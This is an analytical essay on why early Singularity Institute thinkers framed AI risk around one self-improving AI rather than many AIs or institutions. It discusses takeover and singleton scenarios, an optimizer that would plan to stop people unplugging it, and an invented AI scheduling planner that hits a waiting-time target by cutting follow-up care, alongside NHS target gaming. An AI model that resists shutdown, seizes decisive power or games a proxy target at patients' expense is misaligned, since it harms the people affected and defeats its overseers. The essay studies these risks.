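The same evidence is mixed on whether a takeoff would be local. There are only a few leading projects, and they guard their methods, as Yudkowsky expected projects to do in a local takeoff. Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that when OpenAI published its loss figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

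In other respects Hanson's expectations have held up better. The leading companies now all train large language models in broadly the same stages, rather than working on incompatible designs. On nostalgebraist's account, OpenAI's lead after 2024 lasted only until Anthropic had its own speed-up and caught up. Companies may also be less able to keep secrets from each other than they would like. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

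However, a close race today is weak evidence about how the race would end. In the example of two projects a month apart, the leader was only 17 percent ahead after five months, and an observer would have called them evenly matched. Almost all of the gap opened in the last few weeks. Whether that could happen among real laboratories depends on how much of the loop still has to wait for people, experiments and new chips, and on whether a rival could copy or steal the decisive improvements in time.

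## Why the risk analysis settled on a single AI

Nobody at the early Singularity Institute put evolution, markets, corporations, large human groups and a self-improving AI side by side. The table does so for four properties that affect how dangerous an optimizer could be. The entries mostly follow Yudkowsky's own judgments. (He never rated markets in this way, so their row also relies on what economists have shown about trade.)

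| Optimizer | Range of problems | Speed | Consistent preferences | Ability to rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Very wide, but each new part normally has to help as soon as it appears | Hundreds of generations to spread one useful gene | No: versions of a gene can beat one another in a circle | Very rare, as with DNA and sex |
| Markets | Anything people can price, though people supply the ideas | As fast as the traders | Partly: a different spread of wealth gives a different result | Little: traders and lawmakers change the rules |
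| Corporations | Very wide, through their employees | No faster than their employees | Partly: managers pursue somewhat different goals | Slight: they can reorganize, but can't redesign anyone's brain |
| Large human groups | Wide, but best on work that divides into parts | The speed of speech and reading | Often not: majority votes can go round in a circle | Slight: each member must learn a new method separately |
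| Self-improving AI, as Yudkowsky imagined it | Any problem | Far faster than human thought | Yes: one utility function | Complete, down to the machine code |

The AI ranks highest in every column, but it is also the only entry that did not exist. Its properties come from Yudkowsky's description, so the table shows what he feared and is not evidence that anyone was about to build it. The table also doesn't explain why there should be only one AI, since many AIs could match the bottom row. Why the institute worried about AI more than about institutions is a separate question from why it worried about one AI more than about many, and an answer to one may not answer the other.

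### Only the AI had all four properties

Perhaps Yudkowsky compared the candidates and found only one dangerous enough. Much of his writing fits this explanation. In June 2008 he argued that an AI able to rewrite its own optimizing parts would differ sharply from everything before it, and his Arbital page on corporations discusses each of the other differences.

An optimizer's speed also matters, because people have time to object to a slow one, however strong it is. In his 2013 report on the intelligence explosion, Yudkowsky noted that governments and other bureaucracies have much more power than individuals but take weeks or months to react, while individuals can react within minutes or seconds. He wanted to know at what stage an AI would act faster than each of them could react.

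Another of his points distinguishes an AI from a natural process but not from a company. If physicists push a control rod into a pile of uranium, the uranium does not try to push it out, whereas a rational agency will look for a way around whatever obstructs it. A company facing a new tax will do the same, and he counted firms among rational agencies.

The order of events counts against this explanation. Yudkowsky was analysing the dangers of a self-improving AI by 2001. When Goetz wrote about corporations ten years later, Yudkowsky mostly discussed the politics of people who make such comparisons, and Muehlhauser compared organizations with AI in 2012 because Benthall had asked him about them. Comparisons made ten years later can't have caused the choice to focus on a single AI, though they can defend it. Self-improvement is the exception, since it was part of the argument from the start.

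The four properties also leave the second question open. Yudkowsky needed a local takeoff to get from AI in general to one AI, and he said he wrote in the singular because he expected one. Two footnotes in the 2013 report show how much depended on this expectation. In them, he described Hanson's way of criticizing an argument as two rules. The first is to ask why humans don't also have an ability that someone claims for AIs, a question Yudkowsky called "clearly wise and correct". The second is to notice when an argument assumes a local takeoff, and then to consider many AIs of roughly equal ability. He was less sure that this was useful, "since I do in fact expect a local FOOM".

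He used a forecast to decide which cases deserved study. That is sensible if the forecast is nearly certain, but he did not rule out a distributed takeoff. Someone who gives a single winner an 80 percent chance still needs to account for the other 20 percent.

### A better word than "intelligence"

Perhaps nobody narrowed the concept. At the start of *Optimization*, Yudkowsky said that he expected readers to ask what he meant by "intelligence" and wanted to answer them in advance. He wrote that the notion of a powerful optimization process was "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. For instance, if an AI breaks into the internet, builds molecular machines and clears the solar system of intelligent life, "you are still dead" even if somebody insists that the AI is mechanical and therefore not really intelligent.

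On this reading, Yudkowsky already had his subject, AI, and was looking for a word people would not quibble about. He brought in natural selection and the human mind to help explain the word. *What is the Singularity Summit*, a LessWrong post about the institute's conference, tells the story this way. Natural selection was the first era of optimization, thought is the second, and the third will begin when thought designs an optimizer more powerful than itself. The post moves quickly to the third era and gives markets and governments no era of their own, though they presumably belong to the second.

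This explanation fits the dates well, since it doesn't require Yudkowsky to have surveyed anything. It fits his reply about the nuclear power plant less well. He said there that he chose "optimization processes" over "optimizer" because some results take a whole economy to produce, which is an odd reason if he only wanted a synonym for "AI". And even a term introduced to describe AI can be applied to other optimizers.

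In 2012, when LessWrong reopened the post for discussion as *[SEQ RERUN] Optimization*, a reader wrote that it had partly succeeded if its goal was to replace "intelligence" with something non-experts would argue about less. But the reader thought that understanding optimization was necessary but not sufficient for discussing the global effects of AI. A refrigeration system that could cool Antarctica would reduce disorder on an enormous scale, and the reader saw nothing scary about it. The reader said Yudkowsky was relying on an "unvoiced assumption" that powerful optimizers are intelligent problem solvers.

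The reader was right that a high score in bits does not make a machine dangerous, since the refrigerator can't plan ways to keep someone from unplugging it. To get from optimization power to danger, Yudkowsky had to add something like the table's columns, and in practice he added an agent.

What users of the term "optimization power" wrote about other subjects is what we would expect if it had only ever been a tool for discussing AI. Yudkowsky's posts on natural selection usually lead back to minds or machines. In his one early post about corporations, he asks whether they evolve, not what they steer toward. And nobody at the institute seems to have measured optimization power in bits to learn anything about an institution.

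### From squeezing the future to an agent

Yudkowsky moves from a general process to an agent within a single essay, *My Naturalistic Awakening*. He first describes a process that squeezes the future, then gives it senses, motor instructions, a model of the world and a utility function as he turns to his own earlier mistakes about AI. He wrote that anyone who put in a different utility function would get an optimizer that steered somewhere else. A tax can redirect a market, but nobody can put a utility function into a market or into natural selection.

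Roko, who had protested that his own mind did not work this way, added in the comments that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become utility maximizers. He also warned against building one merely because it was easy to describe mathematically, comparing the formalism to a shiny new hammer that makes everything look like a nail.

Another commenter asked Roko for an example of a mind that was not a utility maximizer. Roko imagined a universe with two possible states, A and B, and a program that alternates between them forever. If the program preferred one state, it would stay there, and if it valued them equally, it would have no reason to alternate. Legg answered that a utility function could assign 1 to the alternating sequence and 0 to everything else. Roko replied that if utility can depend on a whole history, not just the state of the universe at one moment, every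 agent trivially maximizes something. A commenter, Carl, pointed out that the standard theories do use histories, because a pleasure, for example, takes time.

Both sides were right, and the result is awkward for the essay. If utility depends on momentary states, even a two-line program fails to qualify, and many institutions probably fail too. If it depends on histories, everything qualifies, including an economy, whose utility function could assign 1 to exactly what the economy did. Neither version singles out an AI. (The message-length test would reject Legg's function anyway, because "alternate between A and B" is no shorter as a goal than as a program.)

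Roko's objection about minds that modify themselves matters most. If every self-improving system did turn into a utility maximizer, Yudkowsky could have started with any powerful optimizer, even a company, and justifiably ended up with an agent. In his reply, he even mentioned that some things he wanted from a Friendly AI, such as respect for people's self-determination, were hard to express as maximizing utility. He did not say why self-improvement should lead to a utility maximizer.

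Still, a slip in one essay can't have started the institute's interest in AI, which was several years older. Yudkowsky had published the wide definition earlier the same month, and in October he was still writing about "the agent or optimization process". The slip better explains why later writers did not return to the wide definition. Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in 2012 that optimization power applied to "any agent". But after Flint removed the agent from the definition in 2020, a reviewer noticed that pandemics and global warming would count too. This is only one case, but it suggests that the wording affected which risks people considered.

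### A plan to build one

The institute studied AI and also intended to build one. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is a plan for a particular machine. The machine would model people's minds, estimate what better-informed versions of them would want, and look for strong agreement among these wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. The machine could then be replaced with something else if that was what these better-informed versions of people wanted. Before the machine started, a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. After that, the programmers would have no special role.

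The institute's plan works only if its AI has no serious rival. Yudkowsky wrote that the institute would have to find the money and the people, solve the technical problems and start its AI, "all before anyone else throws something together" that merely improves itself. He pictured the institute's AI and the dangerous rival as the same kind of machine with different goals.

Yudkowsky's account of his own youth suggests that he wanted to build an AI before he was afraid of one. At sixteen, he recalled, he thought that he need only create "a really powerful self-improving optimization process and wave it cheerily on its way". He was twenty before he admitted that there was a problem. When he finally saw the danger clearly, he saw it in his own 1997 design, which he worked out would have killed everyone. This is the best evidence that the focus on AI came from his own plan to build one rather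 than from a survey of the world's optimizers.

In 2013, Yudkowsky still hoped for a single winner, as well as predicting one. In his report, he considered the possibility that many competing AIs were the default. Even in that case, he thought, people might be able to give one "nice" project enough money, computers or talented researchers to stay ahead and produce a "Friendly singleton" ("singleton" is Bostrom's term for a single power that makes all the most important decisions). The alternative was what he called, borrowing from Hanson, a "rapacious hardscrapple frontier".

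Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, attacked the politics of this plan in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005). He concluded that the institute (SIAI) thought the only way to get safe AI was to build it before anyone else did. He could hardly imagine the institute beating competitors that included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the US Department of Defense. If it did, he expected the government to take over the project. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977 and, by Hibbard's account, was threatened with prison if he continued or publicized the work.

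Yudkowsky discouraged political argument. When people asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he answered that well-meaning researchers with venture capital were far more likely to write one first, with the same result. He called the rest "screaming about politics" and a distraction. Members of the SL4 mailing list who wanted to argue about what kind of world the AI would create had to donate to the institute. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of argument, and $1,000 bought a pass "until the Singularity".

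Under the plan, the machine was supposed to fail harmlessly if it found no agreement among people's wishes. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone could say no before the final step and humanity would be "no worse off than before". Hibbard's best objection was to ask how this would stop other people from building an AI by some other method, which by Yudkowsky's own account they were already trying to do. After a harmless failure, the institute would have had no AI of its own, and its advice to stay out of politics would have left it no other way to stop its competitors.

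Hibbard was right that money would matter, since Google became one of the leading developers and the institute never built an AI. His complaint that the plan imposed a "final" state on humanity was less fair, because Yudkowsky had described a first step that people's wishes could overrule.

Hibbard also suggested in passing that "we might add human society" to brains and evolution as a third natural example of intelligence. He then proposed his own safe AI rather than discussing dangerous societies. It was also a single machine, a super-intelligence that would keep interacting with people and learn to make them happy in the long run. Hibbard had no share in the institute's plan and disagreed with its politics, so neither the plan nor the politics can explain why he thought in terms of a single AI.

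The habit of writing about a single AI was much older than either man's proposal. The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", which called that machine the last invention people would ever need to make. Yudkowsky quoted the passage on the first page of his 2013 report. Some of the focus on one AI may have been inherited from Good along with the idea.

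Shulman (2011), a researcher at the institute, did consider what groups of people might do to one another. He compared a race between states to build AI with the race for nuclear weapons and named three differences. A small lead in research might turn into a huge military advantage, the risk of a catastrophic accident during development was high, and states would find a treaty harder to verify and enforce. They therefore had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to cooperate. In this account, competition between institutions is part of the danger. However, Shulman thought the race might be "winner-take-all", in which case there would again be one AI, or at least one owner.

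The institute's focus on a single AI outlasted its plan to build one. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares were arguing that nobody should build a superhuman AI, but they still wrote mainly about the single system that a company might train. The focus probably came from the institute's plan, but by then the arguments, or perhaps just habit, were sustaining it.

### "For simplicity"

Muehlhauser and Helm wrote in a footnote to their 2012 chapter that "for simplicity, we speak of a single AI rather than multiple AIs". They acknowledged that several AIs might go through an intelligence explosion at about the same time and compete for resources for years or decades. They thought the consequences might be even harder to predict than those of a single AI, but they had no space to examine them. They left out AIs based on human brains for the same reason.

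The chapter's central thought experiment, the Golem Genie, helps show whether considering only one AI is a harmless simplification. An unstoppable genie announces that it will return in fifty years and enforce throughout the universe whatever moral theory people give it. If they tell it to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a machine that had to minimize suffering would find a way to kill everyone painlessly. They conclude that human values are complex and hard to specify.

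If there were two genies, one for each of these theories, they would have no reason to fight. A universe full of tiny, contented minds would suit them both, because it would contain as much pleasure as possible and no suffering, but there would be no people in it. The chapter's conclusion about human values would still hold, and so would its pessimism. If the two theories did conflict, the result would depend on how the genies fought or bargained, which the chapter doesn't discuss. Muehlhauser and Helm had set aside the case of more than one genie, which they thought might be less predictable.

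Muehlhauser and Helm assumed a single AI for convenience, at least in that chapter, but simplicity can't have been Yudkowsky's main reason. He was making a forecast, which he defended in a public debate with Hanson in June 2011. He argued that the first to benefit from an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the pioneers of farming and industry had of theirs. Hanson disagreed, and wrote in his summary, *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, that it is "quite unlikely" that one team could find an innovation powerful enough to take its AI from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. Yudkowsky would have had no reason to defend such a claim if he had merely found one AI easier to describe.

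### Backgrounds and politics

There is a little evidence that the founders overlooked markets and corporations because they liked them. In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote that he used to be a strict libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but that after more thought he was no longer sure. In 2011 he complained about people "of a certain political bent" who called corporations superintelligences, and he sounded tired of the subject.

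But this explanation doesn't fit the positions people took. Distrust of central power should make people dislike the institute's plan, and sometimes it did. In a comment on *Singletons Rule OK*, a post from the 2008 debate, someone who described a fear of government as "perhaps my only phobia" objected that any singleton would have absolute power, whoever controlled it. Hanson, who trusted markets enough to recommend them for forecasting, was the institute's most persistent critic on this point, while Hibbard, who wanted more politics, imagined one AI.

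Professional background explains somewhat more. Yudkowsky and Hibbard both designed AIs, at least on paper, and thought about one design at a time. Hanson was an economist and thought about economies. In 2008 Yudkowsky had not even thought to count farming as a major innovation. But these are only three people, and each also gave reasons for his view, so we can't separate the influence of his training from that of his arguments. Letters from the institute's early years might help, as might a count of which contemporaries wrote about a single AI and what they had studied. Without such evidence, this remains the weakest of the explanations.

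### Whether the focus was right

Yudkowsky may have focused on a single AI because he started from his own project, but he may still have identified the right danger.

Yudkowsky had a reasonable case for studying AI rather than institutions, and it did not depend on how the subject had first attracted him. Corporations and governments are slow and can't redesign the people in them, so others usually have time to respond. Courts, regulators, economists and journalists were also watching them, while hardly anyone was watching AI. In 2004 he knew of only "a handful of AI projects" that might cause trouble, and of no more than one that was cautious enough about the morality of what it was building. A small nonprofit could do more good working on AI than joining the many people who already worried about corporations. This justifies the institute's choice of subject, but it doesn't show that a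 powerful institution couldn't be dangerous in a similar way, and the institute never did the work needed to show that.

The case for one AI rather than many was weaker because it rested on a single forecast. Bostrom had already described another possibility in 2004, in which competition among many agents might gradually eliminate what people value. The question is still open. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) discusses a future with a single AI, one in which several AIs compete and cooperate in a fairly stable way, and one in which a growing population of AIs copy themselves until they reach the limits of the available energy, first on Earth and eventually perhaps in the galaxy. In the third future, the AIs would then evolve under strong natural selection, as animals have.

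Talking about a single winner also had a drawback, whether or not the forecast was right. Hanson raised it in a November 2008 post, "Total Tech Wars". As MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Total Tech Wars*, summarized it, people who expect AI to be a big win for its developers and a big loss for everyone else may end up in all-out conflict, so it is better not to frame the subject that way. Developers who believe that the winner takes everything will share less and rush. They may even bring about the local takeoff they expect, because secrecy keeps improvements with the developers who made them.

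Yudkowsky had seen part of this problem. One stated aim of his 2004 plan was to avoid giving people "a motive" to fight over the AI's initial instructions. The programmers would get no more say than anyone else, and he joked that if the AI's random settings decided who became ruler of Australia, he would choose them by rolling dice and then auction the dice on eBay. If every developer had made and kept the same promise, they would have lost little by coming second. But rivals had no assurance beyond the institute's promise, and any who doubted it had just as much reason to hurry as they would have had without it.

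## What the measure shows when applied to a hospital

Optimization power is easy to calculate for an invented institution. Suppose a hospital's eye clinic faces ten yes-or-no decisions about the coming year, such as whether to open on Saturdays and whether to keep Tuesday afternoons for follow-up visits. That makes 2^10 = 1,024 possible schedules. The government judges the clinic by how long new patients wait, which gives one ranking of the schedules. A second ranking orders them by how much good they do for all the clinic's patients, though in practice nobody could work it out exactly.

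The managers choose the schedule that ranks 4th by the waiting-time target. Four of the 1,024 schedules are at least as good by that target, and 1,024 ÷ 4 = 256, so the managers exerted 8 bits of optimization power. The same schedule ranks 512th by benefit to patients, which is 1 bit. The hospital then brings in an AI planner, which examines every schedule and finds the one that ranks 1st by the target, which is 10 bits. This schedule ranks 768th by benefit to patients, and 1,024 ÷ 768 is about 1.33, or about 0.4 bits. Perhaps the planner made room for a few more new patients by cutting most of the follow-up visits.

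| Schedule | By the target | By benefit to patients | By harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The managers' choice | 8 bits (4th) | 1 bit (512th) | 1 bit (513th) |
| The AI planner's choice | 10 bits (1st) | 0.4 bits (768th) | 2 bits (257th) |
| A random choice, on average | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits | 1.4 bits |

The planner's schedule increased the clinic's optimization power as measured by the target but reduced it as measured by benefit to patients. A schedule chosen at random would have been better for patients than the planner's about three times in four.

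Scores in the benefit column never fall below zero, even for the worst schedule, so the column doesn't look alarming. Harm becomes visible only when someone reverses the ranking, as in the last column, where the worst schedule would score 10 bits. The planner's 2 bits put its choice in the worst quarter. This isn't evidence that the planner was aiming for harm, since one random choice in four would do as badly. The score also doesn't measure how bad the harm is. The difference between 512th and 768th place could be a slightly longer wait for a few people, or several people going blind.

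The ranks in this example are invented. If the two rankings had agreed, the planner's schedule would have been the best for patients too. English hospitals have provided a lot of evidence about how far the two rankings agree in practice.

### Waiting-time targets in England

In 2001 the British government began to publish ratings of England's NHS trusts, the organizations that run hospitals and ambulances in the tax-funded National Health Service. Each trust got from zero to three stars, and a chief executive whose trust missed the key targets could lose her job. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, compared official figures from before and after:

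| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who spent over four hours in an emergency department | 23% (2002) | 5.3% (April to June 2004) |
| Patients who had waited over nine months for a first planned admission | 185,000 (March 1998) | 41 (March 2005) |
| Ambulance trusts that reached over 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes | 1 of 17 (year to March 2000) | 14 of 17 (year to March 2005) |

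Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings. In March 2003, 10 to 22 percent of patients on their waiting lists had waited over a year for admission, compared with almost none in England.

But most of these figures came from the trusts themselves. Bevan and Hood's *What’s Measured Is What Matters* (2006) collected evidence of "gaming", which includes meeting a target only on paper or at the expense of something that has no target. A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In 2004–05 the official share of emergency patients seen within four hours was 96 percent, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had been seen in that time. In the studies the paper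 cited, between 7 and 33 percent of organizations had gamed a target.

The worst case, at an eye department in Bristol, resembles the invented clinic. The department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years.

The ambulance times also show how an observer can find out which ordering an organization follows. If a trust wants its crews to arrive quickly, a graph of its response times should fall smoothly after the most common times. In some trusts, the graph instead had a spike at eight minutes, which we would expect if the trust wanted *recorded* times under eight minutes, but not if it wanted fast ambulances. Calculating such a trust's optimization power from its own records would give it credit for ambulances that arrived late.

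Patients may still have gained on balance. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had shared England's health policy until 1999 but chose not to adopt its target regime. It found that the targets cut the average wait for planned treatment by 13 days, and the longest waits by considerably more. English hospitals also treated more planned patients without any apparent cut in emergency care. Managers did take some patients off the lists, temporarily or permanently, but the researchers found no sign of harm in the quality measures they examined.

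Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found an even larger benefit from the four-hour target. Every major emergency department in England had the target, so they had no comparison hospitals and instead used the spike in waiting times at four hours to estimate what waits would have been without it. The target shortened affected patients' stays by 21 minutes on average and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14 percent. Hospitals also admitted some patients only to meet the target, which raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 percent. These admissions don't seem to explain the fall in deaths, which differed between groups whose waits had shortened by different amounts but not between groups whose chances of admission had changed by different amounts.

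Some sources question whether the targets helped. *National targets, process transformation and local consequences in an NHS emergency department* cites a systematic review that found the four-hour target did not consistently improve clinical outcomes. According to *Space, place and (waiting) time*, hospitals shortened the longest waits by treating long-waiting patients ahead of more urgent ones. Propper and colleagues looked for this reordering and found none, so it probably wasn't the main reason that waits fell. Stronger evidence comes from a later study, quoted in Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014), which found that official waits fell drastically between 2006 and 2009 but patients' total waiting time in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer in a "work-up" period before they joined the list.

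In the example's terms, the two rankings agreed well enough in emergency departments that pressure to meet the target saved lives, but they disagreed badly in the Bristol eye department. Hospitals and researchers could both record a success against the same kind of target, so the score alone would not have distinguished the two cases.

The government aims for 92 percent of patients to wait less than 18 weeks for planned treatment by 2029. Suppose there are 100 people on a list and 60 of them have waited less than 18 weeks. The figure rises to 60 out of 92, or 65 percent, whether surgeons treat eight of the other 40 or a clerk deletes those eight from the list. Some deletions are proper. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) mentions duplicate entries and referrals to hospitals that don't perform the procedure.

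In March 2026 the NHS reached an interim goal of 65 percent. Experts attributed most of that month's improvement to a record number of "unreported removals", cases that leave the list without any hospital reporting them as complete, according to HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'*. There were 351,835 in March, up from 261,553 in February, according to a Press Association count in Newswav's *Government hits key NHS target to cut waiting times for patients*. The government had been paying for hospitals to check their lists, at £33 for each case closed above an agreed baseline.

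Hospitals were also treating record numbers of people, so the removals don't account for all the progress. But Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, calculated that hospitals completed only 86 cases in May 2025 for every 100 new referrals, while the list was shrinking. They concluded that the public data don't show why the other patients left the list, so an outsider can't tell how many still needed treatment.

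### When an institution has no single ordering

The managers could score 8 bits only because the target gave them a ranking, and many institutions don't have one. The three voters whose majority preferences went round in a circle might, for example, be a hospital board that can afford to expand one of three services:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
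| Finance director | New patients | Follow-up visits | Emergency care |
| Surgeon | Follow-up visits | Emergency care | New patients |
| Patients' representative | Emergency care | New patients | Follow-up visits |

The board votes two to one for new patients over follow-up visits, for follow-up visits over emergency care, and for emergency care over new patients. If it votes on two services first and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins. For example, new patients beat follow-up visits but then lose to emergency care. The chair can therefore get any result she likes by choosing the order of the votes. Someone who watched the board for years might well find a consistent ordering in its decisions, but that ordering would reflect the chair's preferences.

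Majority cycles of this kind can occur but aren't usual. Three people can rank three options in 216 combinations, and 12 of these, or about 6 percent, produce a cycle. That share rises with the number of options, and the hospital has 1,024 schedules to choose from. But a cycle can't arise if the members disagree only about how much to spend and each prefers amounts closer to her own ideal.

A board can also contradict itself about facts and reasons. Suppose its members agree that they should open an evening clinic if new patients are waiting dangerously long *and* the clinic would shorten the wait, but not otherwise:

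| Board member | Are waits dangerously long? | Would the clinic shorten them? | Should we open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance director | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surgeon | Yes | No | No |
| Patients' representative | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. This problem is known as the discursive dilemma, and the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that it extends beyond majority voting. When questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, counts all members equally and settles every question by the same rule.

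The board can vote only on the two reasons and accept whatever follows from them. It then opens a clinic that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit thought a group organized like this could count as an agent with its own views, which were not simply the sum of its members' views. The board can instead vote only on the conclusion. The clinic then stays closed, but the board has no agreed reason for keeping it closed. Changing the voting procedure can therefore change what a hospital steers toward, even if nobody in it has changed her mind.

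A government target avoids much of this difficulty by imposing an ordering from outside. Bevan and Hood noted that public managers often liked targets because the alternative was conflicting, half-stated aims under which they would fail whatever they did. Hospitals under the star ratings were easier to describe as optimizers than hospitals with such aims, and they became much better at hitting their targets. But ministers can be inconsistent too. The Institute for Government's *Performance Tracker 2026* judged that the government was making competing demands on the NHS, which was therefore unlikely to achieve any of its goals.

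### Questions for a study of institutions

If the Singularity Institute had begun a research programme on institutions in 2008, it would first have had to infer each institution's preference ordering from its behaviour rather than its mission statement. The spikes in waiting times are one kind of evidence. Another is what an organization gives up when two aims conflict, as the Bristol department gave up follow-up visits.

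They would then need to ask who can change that ordering. Ministers changed it for English hospitals within a few years, and Scottish ministers chose not to. A manager who could lose her job over a missed target had much less freedom. Even people with formal authority may lack the information to use it. In a letter to the statistics regulator, Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman, listed 26 attempts by members of parliament to learn about the checking of waiting lists and the patients who left them without treatment. By his count, eight got no substantive answer. He had an interest in embarrassing the government, but he quoted an official reply that the health department held no central count of cases removed through checking.

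Money, beds and staff limit a hospital's optimization power, and at present they seem to limit it severely. *NHS likely to fall ‘a long way short’ of waiting times target* (Kirby, 2026) reports a Health Foundation estimate that treating 92 percent of patients will take 35 weeks in 2029, rather than 18. Targets can also limit an institution's power. Soviet factory directors avoided beating the plan by much because planners would then demand more the next year. Having less optimization power can even protect patients. Managers who have time to compare only 16 schedules will typically achieve 4 or 5 bits of optimization, as measured by the target, and will miss most of the ways to meet it that harm patients.

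An AI planner that compares all 1,024 schedules removes that protection, so the programme would also have had to cover what happens when AI makes an institution more powerful without changing its ordering. The result need not be bad for patients. Suppose doctors first reject the three-quarters of schedules that are worst for patients, and the planner picks the best of the remaining 256 by the target. Its choice then scores at least 2 bits when schedules are ranked by benefit to patients. If the two rankings are unrelated, the choice will on average rank about 4th by the target, or about 8 bits. The clinic would do about as well on waiting times as it did under its managers, and its patients would be better off.

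Identifying the worst three-quarters is difficult. Bevan and Hood counted waiting times among the few good measures in health care, and there were no usable data for much of clinical quality. The doctors in the example would probably have to rely on their own judgment, and a planner might find harmful schedules that looked acceptable to them.

Such a programme would also have needed a theory of incentives, because the concept of optimization power doesn't explain why the managers pursued the target. Economists already had such a theory. In 1991 Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed how rewards for some parts of a job can draw effort away from the parts that are hard to measure. Bevan and Hood drew on that work and on Soviet history to explain the gaming, without measuring optimization in bits. They proposed less predictable assessments and independent audits of the data, also by considering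 what managers would do if they expected their gaming to go undetected. Without economists, the institute might have spent years rediscovering such results.

A score also contains no law. Under official guidance, a clinician must agree before a hospital sends a waiting patient back to whoever referred her, and the patient and her family doctor should both get a letter. The calculation can exclude schedules that break these rules, but it can't determine who should enforce them or what the hospital owes a patient who lost her sight because it cancelled her appointment.

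The hardest question the measure leaves out is who has the right to set the target. New patients and follow-up patients would rank the 1,024 schedules differently, and the formula would give each group a score but not show whose ranking the hospital should use. Ministers can claim the right to decide because voters can remove them, while a surgeon can claim to know more about eyes. Choosing between those claims requires a theory of who may decide for other people, and the planner's score against the target would be the same 10 bits no matter who had set it.

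## Later accounts of risk from many interacting optimizers

Patients at the invented eye clinic are worse off because the managers need to hit a target and the AI planner is good at hitting it, though nobody there wants to hurt them. Several writers have described a much larger version of this problem, in which people everywhere lose their influence, or even their lives, without anyone planning it.

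### Evolution among digital minds

The oldest of these accounts is *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) by Bostrom, who was close to the Singularity Institute. He asked whether civilization could go on growing richer and more complex while everything people value gradually disappeared from it. He set aside sudden disasters, such as a self-improving AI with badly chosen goals. A draft had circulated by May 2001, and Hanson was among those who commented on the essay.

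His main scenario begins when people can scan a human brain and run it as software. These "uploads" can copy themselves almost instantly. Some of them start to hire specialized software modules, perhaps for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for decisions about their own lives. Others prefer to think for themselves, but they are less productive, so the others outcompete them. Eventually the economy might consist entirely of modules trading with one another, none of them conscious, which Bostrom called "an uninhabited society". In a second scenario the workers are still conscious, but competition leaves them no time for music, friendship or anything else except work.

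The optimizer is natural selection, which would work much faster on software than on animals. A useful gene might need 768 generations to spread, which is about 19,000 years for humans but just over two years at one generation a day. No upload has to wish anyone harm, since each hires modules for its own ordinary reasons.

Bostrom saw little hope of preventing such minds from arising, because some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure. He preferred to change what competition rewards, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidizing minds that enjoy life. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that didn't. He concluded that only a singleton could control evolution, though the singleton might be a democratic world government or a stable alliance rather than a machine. He also warned that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global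 and permanent.

He announced the finished essay on the SL4 mailing list. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that the essay covered much of what he had been trying to convey, and treated the danger as an argument for a singleton, a single supreme power. Readers of the list therefore knew about a distributed threat in 2004, but they took it as another reason to want a singleton.

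Bostrom claimed only that nobody had good grounds to rule out his scenarios, not that they were likely. He also noted that intelligent competitors can form alliances, which plants and animals mostly can't, so less efficient competitors might survive.

### Fish farms and automated companies

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argued in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) that competition can destroy what people value without any reproduction or advanced technology. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. A filter that stops one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If d farms run without filters, the monthly profits are:

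farm with a filter = $700 − d

farm without a filter = $1,000 − d

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 whatever the others do. The other 999 farms lose $1 each. If every farmer does the same, nobody earns anything, although each would have earned $700 with the filters on.

Alexander named this kind of trap after Moloch, a monstrous god in Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl". Competition is the optimizer: when one competitor sacrifices something valuable for an advantage, the rest have to follow or disappear. He hoped that a superintelligent AI with human values would one day put a stop to it, which is again a single power. (Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* analyses similar traps, but as failures of existing institutions rather than as a threat to humanity.)

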